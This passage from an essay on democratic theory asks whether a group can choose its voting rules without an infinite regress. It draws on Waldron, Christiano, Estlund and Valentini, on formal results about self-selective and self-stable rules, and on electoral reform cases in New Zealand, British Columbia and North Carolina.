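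Waldron returned to the problem in 2010 in *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, which discusses Dworkin's example of an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless one passenger goes overboard. Dworkin thinks the passengers should draw lots, because in a vote, friendships and grudges would determine who dies. Waldron agrees, but he also considers a case where the passengers disagree about whether to draw lots or to pick whoever is least likely to survive anyway. He sees nothing silly or oppressive in debating those two principles and then voting on them.

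Dworkin had already objected that there is "no default decision procedure to decide on decision procedures". A majority that voted to hold an election and then elected the cabin boy as its victim would be no fairer than one that simply threw him overboard. Waldron replies that this objection applies only when voting is one of the options. If the passengers are choosing between drawing lots and deciding by health, they are not using a vote to approve voting. Even if voting is an option, he says that putting it to a vote is not strictly question-begging, because the passengers would be voting on a principle to decide whether to vote on a person.

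Voting on the principle helps when it is general enough that people don't know who will suffer from it. In a lifeboat, everyone can see who is ill, so a vote on whether to choose by lot or by health would be very close to a vote on whether to drown the sick passenger. The friendships and grudges that Dworkin wanted to keep out would influence that vote.

It doesn't help the tennis club either, because there the rule in use and the rule in dispute are the same. Suppose every member votes for the rule that he or she prefers:

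| Rule in use | Votes needed to replace it | Votes for replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 | 17 | Simple majority stays |
| Two-thirds | 27 | 23 | Two-thirds stays |

The members' opinions are the same in both rows, yet the club keeps whichever rule it already has. The existing rule therefore has an advantage, even if the members never claim that it is better. (A rule is called self-stable if it would survive a vote held under its own threshold, and some rules would not.) The advantage disappears if opinion is lopsided enough. If thirty members wanted a simple majority, both rules would give the same result.

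Waldron could reply that this advantage is a side effect. On his account, people privilege a rule only if they treat its use as a sign of its legitimacy, and the club doesn't have to do that. The distinction holds for the settlement claim, since the members can agree to abide by the count just to get home before midnight.

Waldron's distinction gives much less support to the authority claim. If the members use simple-majority voting without claiming that it is legitimate, the vote to keep it can't make it legitimate. When they later vote on fees, the seventeen can say that the club is still using the rule only because it was there. If the twenty-three answer that the earlier vote gave the rule authority, they are no longer merely using it. Waldron himself says that the same practical excuse is available to people who choose an institution by its results, if they can get away with it. His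 distinction therefore explains how a group can act during a dispute about procedures, but gives the group no reason to use majority voting in particular.

### New Zealand and British Columbia

Until the 1990s, New Zealand elected its parliament by plurality, with one member for each district. In 1978 and 1981, the Labour Party won more votes than the National Party but fewer seats. In a referendum in September 1992, about 85% of voters said they wanted a different system, and about 70% of those who chose among four alternatives picked mixed-member proportional representation. Under that system, the parties' shares of a nationwide party vote largely determine their shares of the seats. In November 1993, voters chose it over plurality by about 54% to 46%.

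Neither referendum was circular in the way the club's vote was, because the choice was between two ways of electing a parliament, and a nationwide referendum is neither. Someone who thought districts distorted elections had no reason to think they had distorted either referendum. A parliament elected under the old system wrote the rules for both referendums, but it let a simple majority replace that system.

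The Canadian province of British Columbia made it harder to change its voting system. An assembly of about 160 citizens, most of them chosen at random, recommended the single transferable vote, the system that Waldron's Queen imposed by decree. The provincial government required the proposal to win 60% of the vote in a referendum, as well as majorities in 60% of the districts. In May 2005 it won about 58% of the vote and majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, so the old system stayed.

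The old system stayed in place because the government had added a special threshold that protected it, not because the province used that system to judge the reform. Under the old system, a party that leads in 77 of 79 districts wins a landslide, as the governing party did in 2001 with about 58% of the vote. If the province had judged the reform as it judged parties, the reform would have passed easily. In Waldron's terms, the government privileged the old system rather than merely using it.

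The result in British Columbia depended on which voting system came first. If the province had already had the single transferable vote, and opinion had been the same, 58% support would have been far more than enough to keep it. If British Columbia and New Zealand had swapped rules, British Columbia's reform would have passed and New Zealand's 1993 reform would have failed.

The 60% threshold can still be defended. A province might want evidence of lasting support before it changes how it elects governments, and when British Columbia voted again in 2009, support for the new system fell to about 39%. The old system got about 61%, enough to pass the 60% test, though it hadn't been required to pass that test in 2005. But the argument about lasting support also applies to a system that 58% of voters want to replace, so anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why only the new system must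 show such support.

### A legislature elected from unlawful districts

North Carolina had to decide what to do after a procedure people had already used was found to be defective. In 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ruling that 28 of the state's legislative districts were unlawful racial gerrymanders. The members elected under that map stayed in office until the next election. In 2018 they proposed several state constitutional amendments, including one requiring photo identification to vote and one capping the income tax at 7%. Each proposal needed the support of three-fifths of each house and then a majority of the voters, who approved these two in November.

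The state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued. In *North Carolina NAACP v. Moore* (2022), the state's supreme court held by four votes to three that a legislature elected in this way did not have unlimited power to propose amendments. The majority didn't treat everything the legislature had done as void, because that would have caused chaos. It sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether the members from unlawful districts could have decided whether the proposals passed. If so, the trial court had to consider whether the amendments would shield legislators from accountability, prolong the exclusion of some voters, or discriminate against the voters whom the gerrymander had already harmed.

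This resembles Waldron's first case, with X as the right to districts that don't sort voters by race. The legislature acted while many voters lacked that right. But Waldron's reasoning would apply equally to good and bad decisions. If the same members had proposed an amendment banning racial gerrymanders, that proposal would have had the same defective origin. The court would probably have let it through, because most of the court's questions concern what an amendment does. The majority in effect combined a procedural test with a results-driven one.

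It could do so partly because the court didn't share the defect. North Carolina elects its supreme court justices statewide, so the district lines hadn't affected their selection, and Waldron's argument that courts face the same circularity has less force here. His case against judicial review, as he stated it in 2006, also allows for exceptions because it assumes that a society has democratic institutions in good working order. That assumption is hard to apply to a legislature elected from 28 unlawful districts.

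However, the voters who ratified the amendments also voted statewide, and the dissenting justices accused the majority of putting the judges' will above the people's. This is the dissenters' best argument, since a sound vote might seem to cure a defective proposal. But the voters could only accept or reject what the legislature proposed, so people who might have preferred a different amendment could not vote for it.

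The ruling struck down neither amendment. In November 2022, Republicans won two seats on the court, turning a 4–3 Democratic majority into a 5–2 Republican one. The following April, in a separate case, *Holmes v. Moore*, the new majority upheld the law that put the identification requirement into practice, reversing a decision the old majority had made four months earlier. The law and the state constitution's rules on voting had not changed between the two decisions, but the court had, because a majority of voters had elected different judges.

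## Does voting on voting rules ever reach a stable answer?

The tennis club is arguing about two voting rules, and a vote held under either rule would keep that rule. Social choice theorists, who use mathematics to study how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, ask how general this is. Because a group could choose its decision rule by any of several rules, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), "How is the rule itself chosen?" Barbera and Jackson point out in *Choosing How to Choose* (2000, final version 2004) that Buchanan and Tullock then avoided the question by concentrating on unanimous consent.

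### Going up a level

With the 21 voters, A won under plurality, B under the runoff and C under pairwise comparison. Suppose they vote on which of these rules to use. If they care only about who wins, each will rank the rules in the same order as the candidates those rules elect.

| Voters | Ranking of the options | Ranking of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, C, B | Plurality, pairwise, runoff |
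| 7 | B, C, A | Runoff, pairwise, plurality |
| 6 | C, B, A | Pairwise, runoff, plurality |

Each way of counting then gives the same totals as before, so each rule selects itself. Plurality wins under plurality, the runoff wins under the runoff, and pairwise comparison beats both other rules head to head.

The voters might then argue about which rule to use for choosing the rule. But using plurality at that level leads to plurality at the level below, and so to A. The voters would therefore rank the rules exactly as before, at that level and at every higher one.

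This happens because they are choosing between the same three results under different names. A voting rule is neutral if renaming the options changes only the name of the winner, and all three rules are neutral. If each rule on the menu picks a different option, and every option is picked by some rule, then every neutral rule on the menu selects itself. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko 2008) gives an example with 19 voters and four options, in which plurality, the runoff, the Borda count and pairwise comparison produce four different winners and each selects itself.

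The most demanding premise of the regress objection is that disagreement recurs at every level. This is provably true for these 21 voters. But they disagree about rules only because they want different winners, whereas the objection requires reasonable disagreement about what is fair.

The deadlock also depends on which rules are available. Without the runoff, the seven voters who wanted it will back pairwise comparison, which then beats plurality by 13 to 8 even under plurality voting. Both remaining rules select pairwise comparison, so the regress stops after one step and C wins. The regress also stops after one step with any other two rules from this example that would elect different options, because plurality, the runoff, pairwise comparison and the Borda count all amount to simple majority when there are only two options and no tie.

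Supporters of C might conclude that pairwise comparison is the best rule, since it would beat either of the others in a direct vote. Supporters of A can reply that this begs the question, because pairwise comparison itself uses that test. They could also ask who removed the runoff from the options.

### Rules that always select themselves

A group can also vote out the rule it is using. In the earlier example of five voters, three rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Plurality elects A and the Borda count elects B. If the voters use the Borda count to choose between these two rules, plurality wins by three points to two.

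The economist Semih Koray asked whether any rule is safe from this. He called a rule universally self-selective if it would select itself whatever the voters' preferences, however many options they had, and whatever finite set of rival rules they compared it with. Rules that elect the same option tie, and the rule only has to win under some way of breaking the ties. In *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. A unanimous rule elects any option that everyone ranks first. The theorem requires at least three options, applies to rules that always produce exactly one winner, and assumes that voters know each other's preferences and judge rules only by their results.

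A rule is dictatorial, in the technical sense used here, if one particular voter's first choice always wins, whatever everyone else prefers. Such a rule selects itself because no other rule could suit that voter better. A rule that always elected one voter's last choice would also select itself, but it isn't unanimous.

The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's result about group rankings. Plurality selected itself over pairwise comparison when the runoff was an option and selected pairwise comparison when it wasn't, although nobody's view of those two rules had changed. Koray showed that a universally self-selective rule leads to a group ranking that respects unanimous preferences and in which a third option can't change the order of the other two. Arrow had proved that with three or more options, only dictatorships have both properties.

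The theorem rules out one defence of a voting rule, which is that voters using it would always choose it. Only a dictatorship meets that standard, and almost everyone thinks dictatorship unfair, so self-selection is poor evidence of fairness. But the theorem doesn't show that fair procedures are impossible or incoherent. Koray and Slinko complain that the test compares a rule with even the "most ridiculous rules", which no society would consider using. A voter who thinks the Borda count fair has no reason to give it up just because it would lose to some absurd rival in a case that may never arise.

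Koray and Slinko tried making the test easier by allowing only efficient rivals, which never elect an option if everyone prefers the same other option. Apart from dictatorship, only one kind of rule then passes against a sufficiently varied set of rivals. It elects whichever efficient option one chosen voter likes least. This puts that voter at an unfair disadvantage and can treat others badly as well, although Koray and Slinko observe that the result depends on everybody's preferences and gives nobody an unfair advantage. In the example with 21 voters, all three options are efficient, so A would win if the chosen voter were one of the 13 who rank it last.

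### Thresholds that survive their own vote

Barbera and Jackson study a narrower case, in which voters choose between the status quo and one proposed change, and a rule is just a threshold, *s*. The change passes if at least *s* of the *n* voters support it. A threshold *s* is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than *s* voters prefer that threshold to *s*. This is easier to satisfy than Koray's test, because a threshold can stay in place without winning a vote, as long as no alternative gets the *s* votes needed to replace it.

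Suppose five voters have ideal thresholds of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and each prefers thresholds nearer to his or her ideal.

| Threshold in use | Most votes for any one replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Replaced |
| 2 | 5 | Replaced |
| 3 | 3 (for threshold 4) | Replaced |
| 4 | 2 (for threshold 3) | Stays |
| 5 | 4 (for threshold 4) | Stays |

If the group starts with simple majority, three of the five voters vote to replace it with a threshold of 4. Only two voters would go back, and they would now need four votes, so the threshold of 4 survives. But if the group starts by requiring unanimity, the one voter who likes that rule can block any change. A threshold of 5 is therefore also self-stable, even though the other four voters would rather have a threshold of 4.

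This example simply assigns people their ideals. Barbera and Jackson instead derive them from how likely each voter is to support change. In their model, a voter doesn't know what future proposals will be, but has some probability *p* of favouring the next one, independently of everyone else. The voter's utility is 1 if the group's decision matches his or her view and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected utility of a threshold is

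*U*(*s*) = *p* × Pr(at least *s* − 1 of the others favour the change) + (1 − *p*) × Pr(at most *s* − 1 of the others favour it).

If everyone has the same *p* and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. (With an even number, exactly half the votes is self-stable as well.) This is true even if everyone is 99% likely to oppose any change, though one might expect such voters to want a high threshold. They don't, because each voter thinks about the cases in which the threshold would matter. If seven people out of ten turned out to favour a proposal, any given voter would probably be one of the seven, so each would want it to pass.

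Simple majority rule may not last when some voters are more likely than others to favour change. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, six of ten voters each have a 99% chance of favouring change and the other four each have a 1% chance. If exactly four people support a proposal, they almost certainly all belong to the six, so each of the six has nearly a two-thirds chance of being a supporter and wants the proposal to pass. The six therefore prefer a threshold of 4 votes, and by similar reasoning the cautious four prefer 8. Under simple majority, which requires six votes, the six can lower the threshold to 4. But four votes are then enough to change the rule, so the cautious four can raise the threshold to 8, and the six won't have the votes to lower it again. Only thresholds of 7 and 8 are self-stable.

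Sometimes no threshold is self-stable. Suppose three of five voters have an even chance of favouring change, one has a chance of 3/8, and one a chance of 3/16. Their ideal thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. When the threshold is 3, the first three voters lower it to 2. Two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the other two raise it to 3 again. The group could alternate between 2 and 3 forever.

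Barbera and Jackson prove that groups with only two types of voter always have a self-stable threshold. They also prove that if a group has none, swapping each voter's chances of favouring and opposing change produces a group that has one. They infer that fewer than half of possible groups lack a self-stable threshold. Finally, they prove that every group has one if it rules out thresholds below simple majority. In the group of five voters, simple majority would then be stable, because nobody could propose the threshold of 2. Groups have an independent reason to rule out such thresholds, since otherwise the two halves of an evenly divided group could keep reversing each other's decisions.

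Self-stability doesn't make a threshold legitimate. Both rules the tennis club compares are stable, so stability gives the members no reason to choose one over the other. A threshold can also survive because those who dislike it lack the votes to remove it, as with the five voters stuck with unanimity. Self-stability may show that the settlement claim is secure, since the group won't keep reopening the question, but it doesn't explain why the losers should obey.

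### A separate rule for amendments

Many constitutions require more votes to change a voting rule than to pass a law. Barbera and Jackson model this with a pair of thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for replacing the ordinary threshold. They call a pair self-stable if no proposal to replace the ordinary threshold would get enough votes to pass, and such a pair always exists. One example is simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments. Another is the median of the voters' ideal thresholds for ordinary decisions and any threshold of simple majority or higher for amendments.

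Using simple majority for ordinary decisions and requiring unanimity to change that rule is a stable arrangement. Some voter's ideal threshold is always simple majority or higher, and some voter's is always simple majority or lower, so no change to the ordinary threshold will please everyone. But this means one voter who is content with the rule can block a change that everyone else wants.

The more familiar arrangement, in which ordinary decisions need a simple majority and amendments need two-thirds, can be unstable. Suppose that 11 of 16 voters are very likely to favour change and five are very unlikely to. The eleven would like to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions to six votes, and they have enough votes to do so. Barbera and Jackson show that a two-thirds requirement protects simple majority if at least a third of voters don't want a higher threshold and at least a third don't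 want a lower one. A group with too many voters who favour change doesn't meet the second condition.

It is also a bad idea to let a smaller majority change a voting rule than the rule itself requires for decisions. Until 2000, school bond measures in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55%. The proposition passed with 53.4% of the vote, less than even the new requirement.

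The regress objection raises the question of which threshold governs changes to the amendment threshold. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge that one could keep adding levels, but in effect they use the same amendment threshold for all of them. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but it stops the regress by assumption, and someone who disputes the amendment threshold has no reason to accept that assumption.

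### Voting to take away votes

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that count everyone's vote equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, also allows rules that give some voters more power than others, or give some no power at all. The work is partly motivated by decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online groups that run on software their members can change by voting. A badly chosen rule might concentrate power among a few members.

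Suppose five people decide everything by simple majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. A voter gets their way if at least two of the other four agree, which happens 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the time. If three of them take the vote away from the other two and decide by majority among themselves, each of the three needs only one of the other two to agree, which happens 75% of the time. The three would gain from the change, and under simple majority they have enough votes to make it.

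Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if voters using it would reject every replacement. His starkest theorem concerns voters like these, whose views are independent and evenly balanced. It covers rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and unanimous votes always succeed, and it assumes that voters may support a change even if they are indifferent to it. Under these conditions, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. Even the ruling group of three can be replaced. Two of its members could agree to let either of them pass a proposal alone. Each would gain from this as often as she lost, so neither has any reason to agree, but if they do, either one can then make herself dictator.

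That last step depends on careless voters. If indifferent voters support the existing rule instead, some other rules survive. Gafni looks for rules that would then last whatever the voters jointly believe about future decisions, and finds three kinds:

- dictatorship;
- majority voting within a fixed group of three;
- a rule that gives one voter a veto but requires that voter to find a partner from a certain list before passing anything.

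Barbera and Jackson found that simple majority was stable with the same evenly balanced voters. The results differ because the voters have different rules to choose from. Simple majority is stable when every available rule gives people equal votes, but can be unstable when a majority may vote to exclude the minority. So in these models, the options have to be limited to rules with equal votes before anyone votes, and a proceduralist still has to defend equal voting by some other argument.

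Some otherwise unstable rules survive if voters think ahead. Barbera and Jackson's six change-minded voters would not lower the threshold to 4 if they foresaw that the other four would raise it to 8. Gafni's computer searches found rules for groups of four and five that survive only because voters anticipate what would follow a change, although he has no general proof for larger groups. But simple majority remains unstable among the five equal voters even with foresight, because the group of three that would replace it is stable. It may help more if voters want to make correct decisions as well as get their own way. In another version of Gafni's model, larger ruling groups are stable when voters care less about exploiting the group's resources and when each is less likely to know the right answer alone.

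A separate amendment rule also helps make voting rules stable. If amendments require unanimity and indifferent voters support the existing rule, then majority voting within any odd-numbered group is stable. That group could be the whole electorate or a single dictator, so the amendment rule protects dictatorship just as well as democracy. Gafni also doubts that a separate rule would give much protection in practice, because people who control budgets, appointments and emergency powers under the ordinary rule may be able to make the amendment rule ineffective without repealing it.

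All these models take the list of voters as given. Gafni's rules can take all influence away from people on the list, or restore it, but cannot add anyone to the list. To apply these models to the tennis club, someone would first have to say whether it has forty voters or fifty, which is what the members and their guests disagree about.

### Deciding without agreeing on a procedure

Perhaps a group can decide without first choosing a procedure. Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, assumes that a group's own views about procedure should determine how it decides, a premise he calls procedural autonomy. Each person names the procedure they think is right. The group then applies each person's procedure to everyone's votes and adopts the most common result.

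Suppose that 8 of the 21 voters think plurality is the right rule, 5 favour pairwise comparison, 4 the Borda count and 4 the runoff. These are judgments about fairness, so they needn't match the voters' preferences between A, B and C. Plurality elects A, the runoff elects B, and pairwise comparison and the Borda count both elect C. If each voter counts towards the candidate their favoured rule elects, C wins with 9 votes to A's 8 and B's 4, even though plurality has more supporters than any other rule.

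Dietrich prefers this to voting on procedures for three reasons. A higher-level vote might select a procedure nearly as controversial as its rivals. People who disagree about procedures are also unlikely to agree about how to choose one, since there may be many more procedures than options, and procedures are harder to compare. If people don't agree, they may have to go up another level, and then another.

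His method works best when people with different ideas of fairness would reach the same decision. If thirty members of the tennis club had voted for the new fees, the fees would have passed under both simple majority and two-thirds, and nobody would have needed to say which rule was right. People often settle disputes this way without thinking about it, which may be one reason most disagreements about procedure do little harm.

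With the club's actual vote, however, the two rules give different results. More members believe in simple majority than in two-thirds, so Dietrich's method passes the fees. The seventeen will notice that it does so by simple majority, and they could accept procedural autonomy and still object to this way of combining their judgments. Dietrich derives his method from a set of axioms, but he concedes that it uses only people's favourite procedures. If people also reported which procedures they thought worst, they would have to choose among several plausible ways to count their views.

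Dietrich also assumes that everyone agrees on a set of permissible procedures and reports their judgments honestly. If each of the 21 voters instead named the procedure that would elect their favourite, choosing from plurality, the runoff and pairwise comparison, A would win, as it does under plurality. Dietrich accepts that the method is easy to manipulate. He uses "legitimate" as a technical term for decisions that respect the group's views about procedure, "whatever their nature", including a preference for monarchy. Someone could agree that a decision was legitimate in this sense but deny that it had any authority.

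### Voters who care about the rules themselves

Dietrich's voters have views about fairness, but most formal work on choosing voting rules assumes that people care only about outcomes. Koray and Slinko mention that Nicolas Houy takes the opposite approach, in which someone might object to dictatorship even when it would benefit them. They consider this point important but think a realistic model would also have to include outcomes.

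A few voters who put fairness before their own interests can end a regress that could otherwise go on forever. Suppose two of the eight voters who want A decide that pairwise comparison is the fairest rule and rank it first, while the other 19 still rank the rules by their winners. Pairwise comparison now has 8 first-place votes, the runoff has 7 and plurality has 6. Pairwise comparison wins under plurality, wins the runoff by 14 to 7, and beats each of the other rules head to head. All three rules select it, so the regress stops after one step.

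But people can also disagree on principle, as the tennis players do, and they can't settle that by asking an expert. Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025), in *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, note that even specialists in voting haven't agreed on a best rule, because they disagree about which criteria matter most.

The political scientist Hannu Nurmi has suggested that people vote on the criteria for judging voting rules instead of on the rules themselves. They might rank properties such as monotonicity, which means that extra support never hurts an option, or the Condorcet winner criterion, which requires a rule to elect any option that would beat every other one head to head. The group would combine these rankings and see which voting rules have the properties it values most. This should make it harder for people to vote for the rule that favours their own side, since it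 is less obvious who will benefit from a general property.

Suzuki and colleagues work through an example with three voters, six criteria and seven voting rules. One of Nurmi's methods gives each criterion a Borda score based on the voters' rankings, then scores each voting rule by adding up the scores of the criteria it satisfies. Two rules based on pairwise comparisons, Copeland's and Kemeny's, tie for first place with 54 points each. The Borda count gets 41, so the group has used the Borda count to conclude that it should use a different rule. Nurmi thought Kemeny's rule might be a better way to combine the rankings of criteria, but then the group would have to choose between Kemeny's rule and the Borda count before it could begin.

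## Can a principle of equality stop the regress?

If every vote on voting rules needs a rule of its own, perhaps the regress has to end at a principle instead of a vote. Several philosophers think that principle is equality. On this view, people may dispute fees, taxes and voting rules, but they can't reasonably dispute that everyone counts equally, and this principle determines how they should decide the rest.

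To stop the regress, a principle of equality must be free of the disagreement that affects other principles of justice, and it must select a procedure. If people disagree about it in the same way, the tennis club might as well have stopped at a principle about fees. If the twenty-three and the seventeen can both accept it and keep their own voting rules, it doesn't settle what the treasurer should charge.

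### Christiano's public equality

Christiano, who raised the regress objection against Waldron, has a theory of this kind. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) argues from a principle of justice to democracy. The argument runs as follows, with some details from *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano 2015).

1. A political society exists to establish justice, and justice requires it to advance its members' interests equally.
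2. People disagree about what this requires, and everyone's judgment is fallible. It is also biased, because each person has limited experience and understands some people's interests better than others.
3. Someone whose judgment counts for less therefore has good reason to think that his or her interests count for less too. People also have an interest in feeling at home in their society, and in having others recognise them as equals.
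4. So a society must treat people as equals in a way that they can see. This is public equality.
5. People can't see it in the laws themselves, because they disagree about which laws treat everyone as equals.
6. They can see it in an equal say over the laws. When people must decide together, democracy is the only way to achieve public equality.

A club member who has never struggled to pay a bill may honestly misjudge what a higher fee means to a pensioner. Although the pensioner can't check whether the others have given her interests due weight, she can see that she has the same vote as everyone else. She can argue for the fee she thinks is just and, if she loses, still see that she was treated as an equal in the vote.

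Christiano also derives liberal rights and an economic minimum from public equality. He thinks a democratic decision that clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights has no authority, even if it only stops one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He is therefore not a pure fair proceduralist. In his view, the state's purpose is justice, and equality limits how people may pursue it.

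People who disagree about justice may also disagree about public equality. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider raised this objection, arguing that the principle is itself controversial. Christiano replied that it sets only a minimum, and that he sees "a certain kind of agreement" on it in advanced liberal democracies. There may be such agreement on the right to vote, but many libertarians in those countries reject a guaranteed economic minimum. Even universal agreement in those societies wouldn't explain why the principle binds someone who stops agreeing.

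Christiano's better answer is to deny that a binding decision must rest on something nobody reasonably rejects. People usually defend this requirement by saying it is oppressive to live on terms one doesn't accept. He thinks it can be just as oppressive to live in a society that ignores principles one does accept. If the state allows research that destroys fertilised eggs, people who think the eggs are persons must contribute to a society they believe permits murder. If it forbids the research, others must watch patients suffer because of a belief they reject.

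In *Debate*, Estlund (2009) replies that only some of these burdens are coercive. He discusses Christiano's example of Julie, who thinks that employers should hire strictly by qualifications. If the state enforces her view, it threatens to punish employers who disagree. If it doesn't, Julie has to live under a policy she dislikes, but the state isn't coercing her. This reply works better in Julie's case than in the tennis club's, because the club will make its members pay under either scheme.

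If Christiano is right, public equality has to be true but doesn't have to be beyond objection. The twenty-three might then ask why they can't enforce the truth about fees. He can answer that they would be putting their own biased judgment above everyone else's, which an equal vote doesn't do. Acting on a vote does differ in this way from acting on a view of justice. But people's judgments about procedures are biased too, and the members who think simple majority is fair are the ones who win under it.

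### Extra votes for graduates

Public equality rules out some procedures fairly clearly. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggested that an autocrat who produced just outcomes would satisfy public equality. Christiano answers that everyone without power would have reason to think the autocrat was neglecting their interests. He says much the same about plural voting, which gives some citizens extra votes because they supposedly judge better. John Stuart Mill recommended plural voting, and Britain used a version for some years.

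Estlund doubts that giving graduates extra votes must express unequal regard for people's interests. The policy could be publicly justified on the grounds that graduates judge better, without implying that their interests matter more. Other citizens might suspect that the graduates will make mistakes, but democracies also make mistakes, and suspecting people of error is different from accusing them of bias.

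Christiano's premise about bias supports his argument. If people understand interests like their own best, graduates will tend to favour graduates without meaning to. But a revised scheme could preserve every region and income group's share of the total vote and give graduates extra votes only within their group. That would remove some of the bias, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the remaining bias showed a lack of regard for non-graduates.

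The principle is even less help to the tennis club. Each of the forty members has one vote under either rule, so each side can say that its own rule visibly treats everyone as equals.

### Thin and thick disagreement

In *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, Valentini starts from equal respect, the principle that a society's rules should be justifiable to all its members as rational and autonomous people. She argues that whether equal respect requires democracy depends on how people disagree.

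In thin disagreement, people disagree about which policies are just but agree about what would make a policy just. If all citizens thought a just policy was one that maximised average well-being, they could still disagree about taxes, but only about their effects. Valentini compares them to friends who must split a long restaurant bill before a film starts. If Jacopo is by far the best at arithmetic, they should accept his figures, and doing so disrespects nobody. Experts on justice could govern in the same way. Democracy might still help prevent abuses of power, or pool knowledge if many people had some, but justice wouldn't require it for its own sake.

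In thick disagreement, people also disagree about what would make a policy just. One citizen looks to God's commands, another to overall well-being, and a third to the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. They would therefore defer to different experts. A state that imposed one of these views would fail to respect citizens who reasonably held another. Valentini concludes that equal respect then requires an equal say in discussing and deciding the matter. Justice can therefore require a vote even though the result may be unjust, as she thinks most people would say of the 2009 Swiss referendum that banned new minarets.

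The club's dispute is thick because one side thinks fairness depends on what people can afford, and the other thinks it depends on what they use. If they all agreed that the just fee was whichever kept the most members, the treasurer could work it out.

Valentini asks why equal respect isn't open to the same kind of disagreement, and offers three possible answers without choosing between them:

- All the main moral codes include equal respect in some form, and codes that reject it usually depend on factual mistakes.
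- Equal respect is a rule for reasoning about justice, under which a moral claim is valid only if it can be justified to all rational people.
- Western liberals are so committed to it that they can't think about justice without it.

The first answer supports only a very general principle. The second restates the demand for justifiability, which Raz and Christiano reject. The third is candid, but it gives no reason to anyone who isn't a western liberal. Valentini also counts a view as reasonable only if it is broadly consistent with equal respect, so by definition nobody can reasonably reject equal respect. This definition identifies the people her argument addresses, but it doesn't show that anyone else is mistaken.

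Valentini's argument does more to select a procedure. A lottery held without discussion ignores people's reasons, and one held after discussion may choose an outcome that fewer people accept. Majority rule ensures that as many people as possible accept the outcome, which she considers the closest we can get in practice to justifying it to everyone. This favours the twenty-three. The seventeen could answer that if the ideal is to justify new terms to everyone, a rule requiring wider support comes closer to it.

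Valentini concedes that lotteries might show more respect than voting when there are three or more options, because voters who know more about other people's preferences can manipulate the result. She replies that discussion makes people less inclined to do this, and that her theory sets such "pathologies" aside. But the 21 voters choosing between A, B and C were all sincere, and the four voting rules still produced three winners. Their disagreement about the rules was also thick, because they disagreed about what makes a rule fair. By Valentini's reasoning, they should settle it democratically, which would require a voting rule.

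### Why not flip a coin?

Estlund argues that fairness can't explain why people should vote, because a coin flip is at least as fair. He thinks people arrive at a fair procedure by setting aside whatever they dispute. If the club's members agree on the best fee, they can adopt it. If they don't, but agree about who would choose best, they can put that person in charge. If they dispute that too, they may still agree to satisfy as many members as possible, and so hold a vote. If they dispute even that, they can only choose at random.

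A coin flip is the fairest procedure in this sense, because nothing about any member affects the result. Yet hardly anyone would want to make laws that way, as Waldron agrees. Estlund concludes that fairness has only occasional value. A parent who buys a cinema ticket for her own child and not for the neighbour's hasn't used a fair procedure, but she hasn't been unfair either.

Waldron suggested an answer: majority voting gives each person a greater chance of deciding the outcome than a lottery does, while keeping the chances equal. Estlund accepts the mathematics. If a group has an odd number of voters, *n*, and the others are each equally likely to vote either way, one voter's chance of breaking a tie is

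C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) / 2^(*n* − 1),

where C counts the ways of dividing the other voters evenly. In a lottery that picks one person's view at random, the chance is 1/*n*. With five voters the chances are 37.5% and 20%, and with 101 voters they are about 8% and 1%.

But Estlund asks why anyone should value being decisive, since neither fairness nor equal respect explains why they should. The figures also show that people who valued being decisive would want very small legislatures.

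Giving members the greatest equal chance of deciding the outcome doesn't settle the club's dispute either. If each member is equally likely to vote for or against a change, one member's chance of being decisive is about 12.5% when a proposal needs 21 votes and 1.5% when it needs 27. If each member is two-thirds likely to vote for a change, the chance is about 2% with the 21-vote rule and 13% with the 27-vote rule. The twenty-three and the seventeen could therefore both appeal to this principle and disagree about how often members want change.

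Christiano's more general reply to the coin flip is that it makes no sense to want an equal share of something unless more of it is better, so he thinks equal power must mean equal power at the highest possible level. Estlund answers with the example of three friends choosing a film. They may not care which film they see, and so be happy to choose at random, but still insist that if they vote, each of them gets one vote. They want equal power without wanting more of it. Most people do want more power in politics, but then a theory of equality has to add that power over the laws is worth having.

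### A procedure that also decides well

Under Estlund's alternative, epistemic proceduralism, a procedure has authority only if it is acceptable from every qualified point of view and tends to produce good decisions. This differs from Dworkin's results-driven test because a procedure can fail however good its results are. Rule by experts fails because qualified people dispute who the experts are. A coin flip avoids this dispute but does nothing to find a good answer. A large and varied group that discusses a question before voting might do better.

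The difficulty is that people disagree about which answers are good. Estlund replies that scientists have the same problem. They seldom know the truth in advance, so they have to argue that a method is reliable whatever the truth turns out to be. He hopes someone can defend democracy in the same way, without first choosing a theory of justice.

Valentini thinks a vote cannot be defended as a way to find just laws when disagreement is thick, meaning that people disagree about what makes a law just. Doctors trust a blood test for HIV because they agree that having HIV depends on what is in the blood. People in thick disagreement have no comparable reason to trust a vote. She seems right about the hardest cases. Someone who thinks that justice is God's will, and that priests know it best, has no reason to expect the average citizen to find it. But many political mistakes come from ignorance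 of how a law will affect people, and such mistakes count against a law on almost any theory of justice. A varied group of people may correct these mistakes through discussion even if they never agree about justice.

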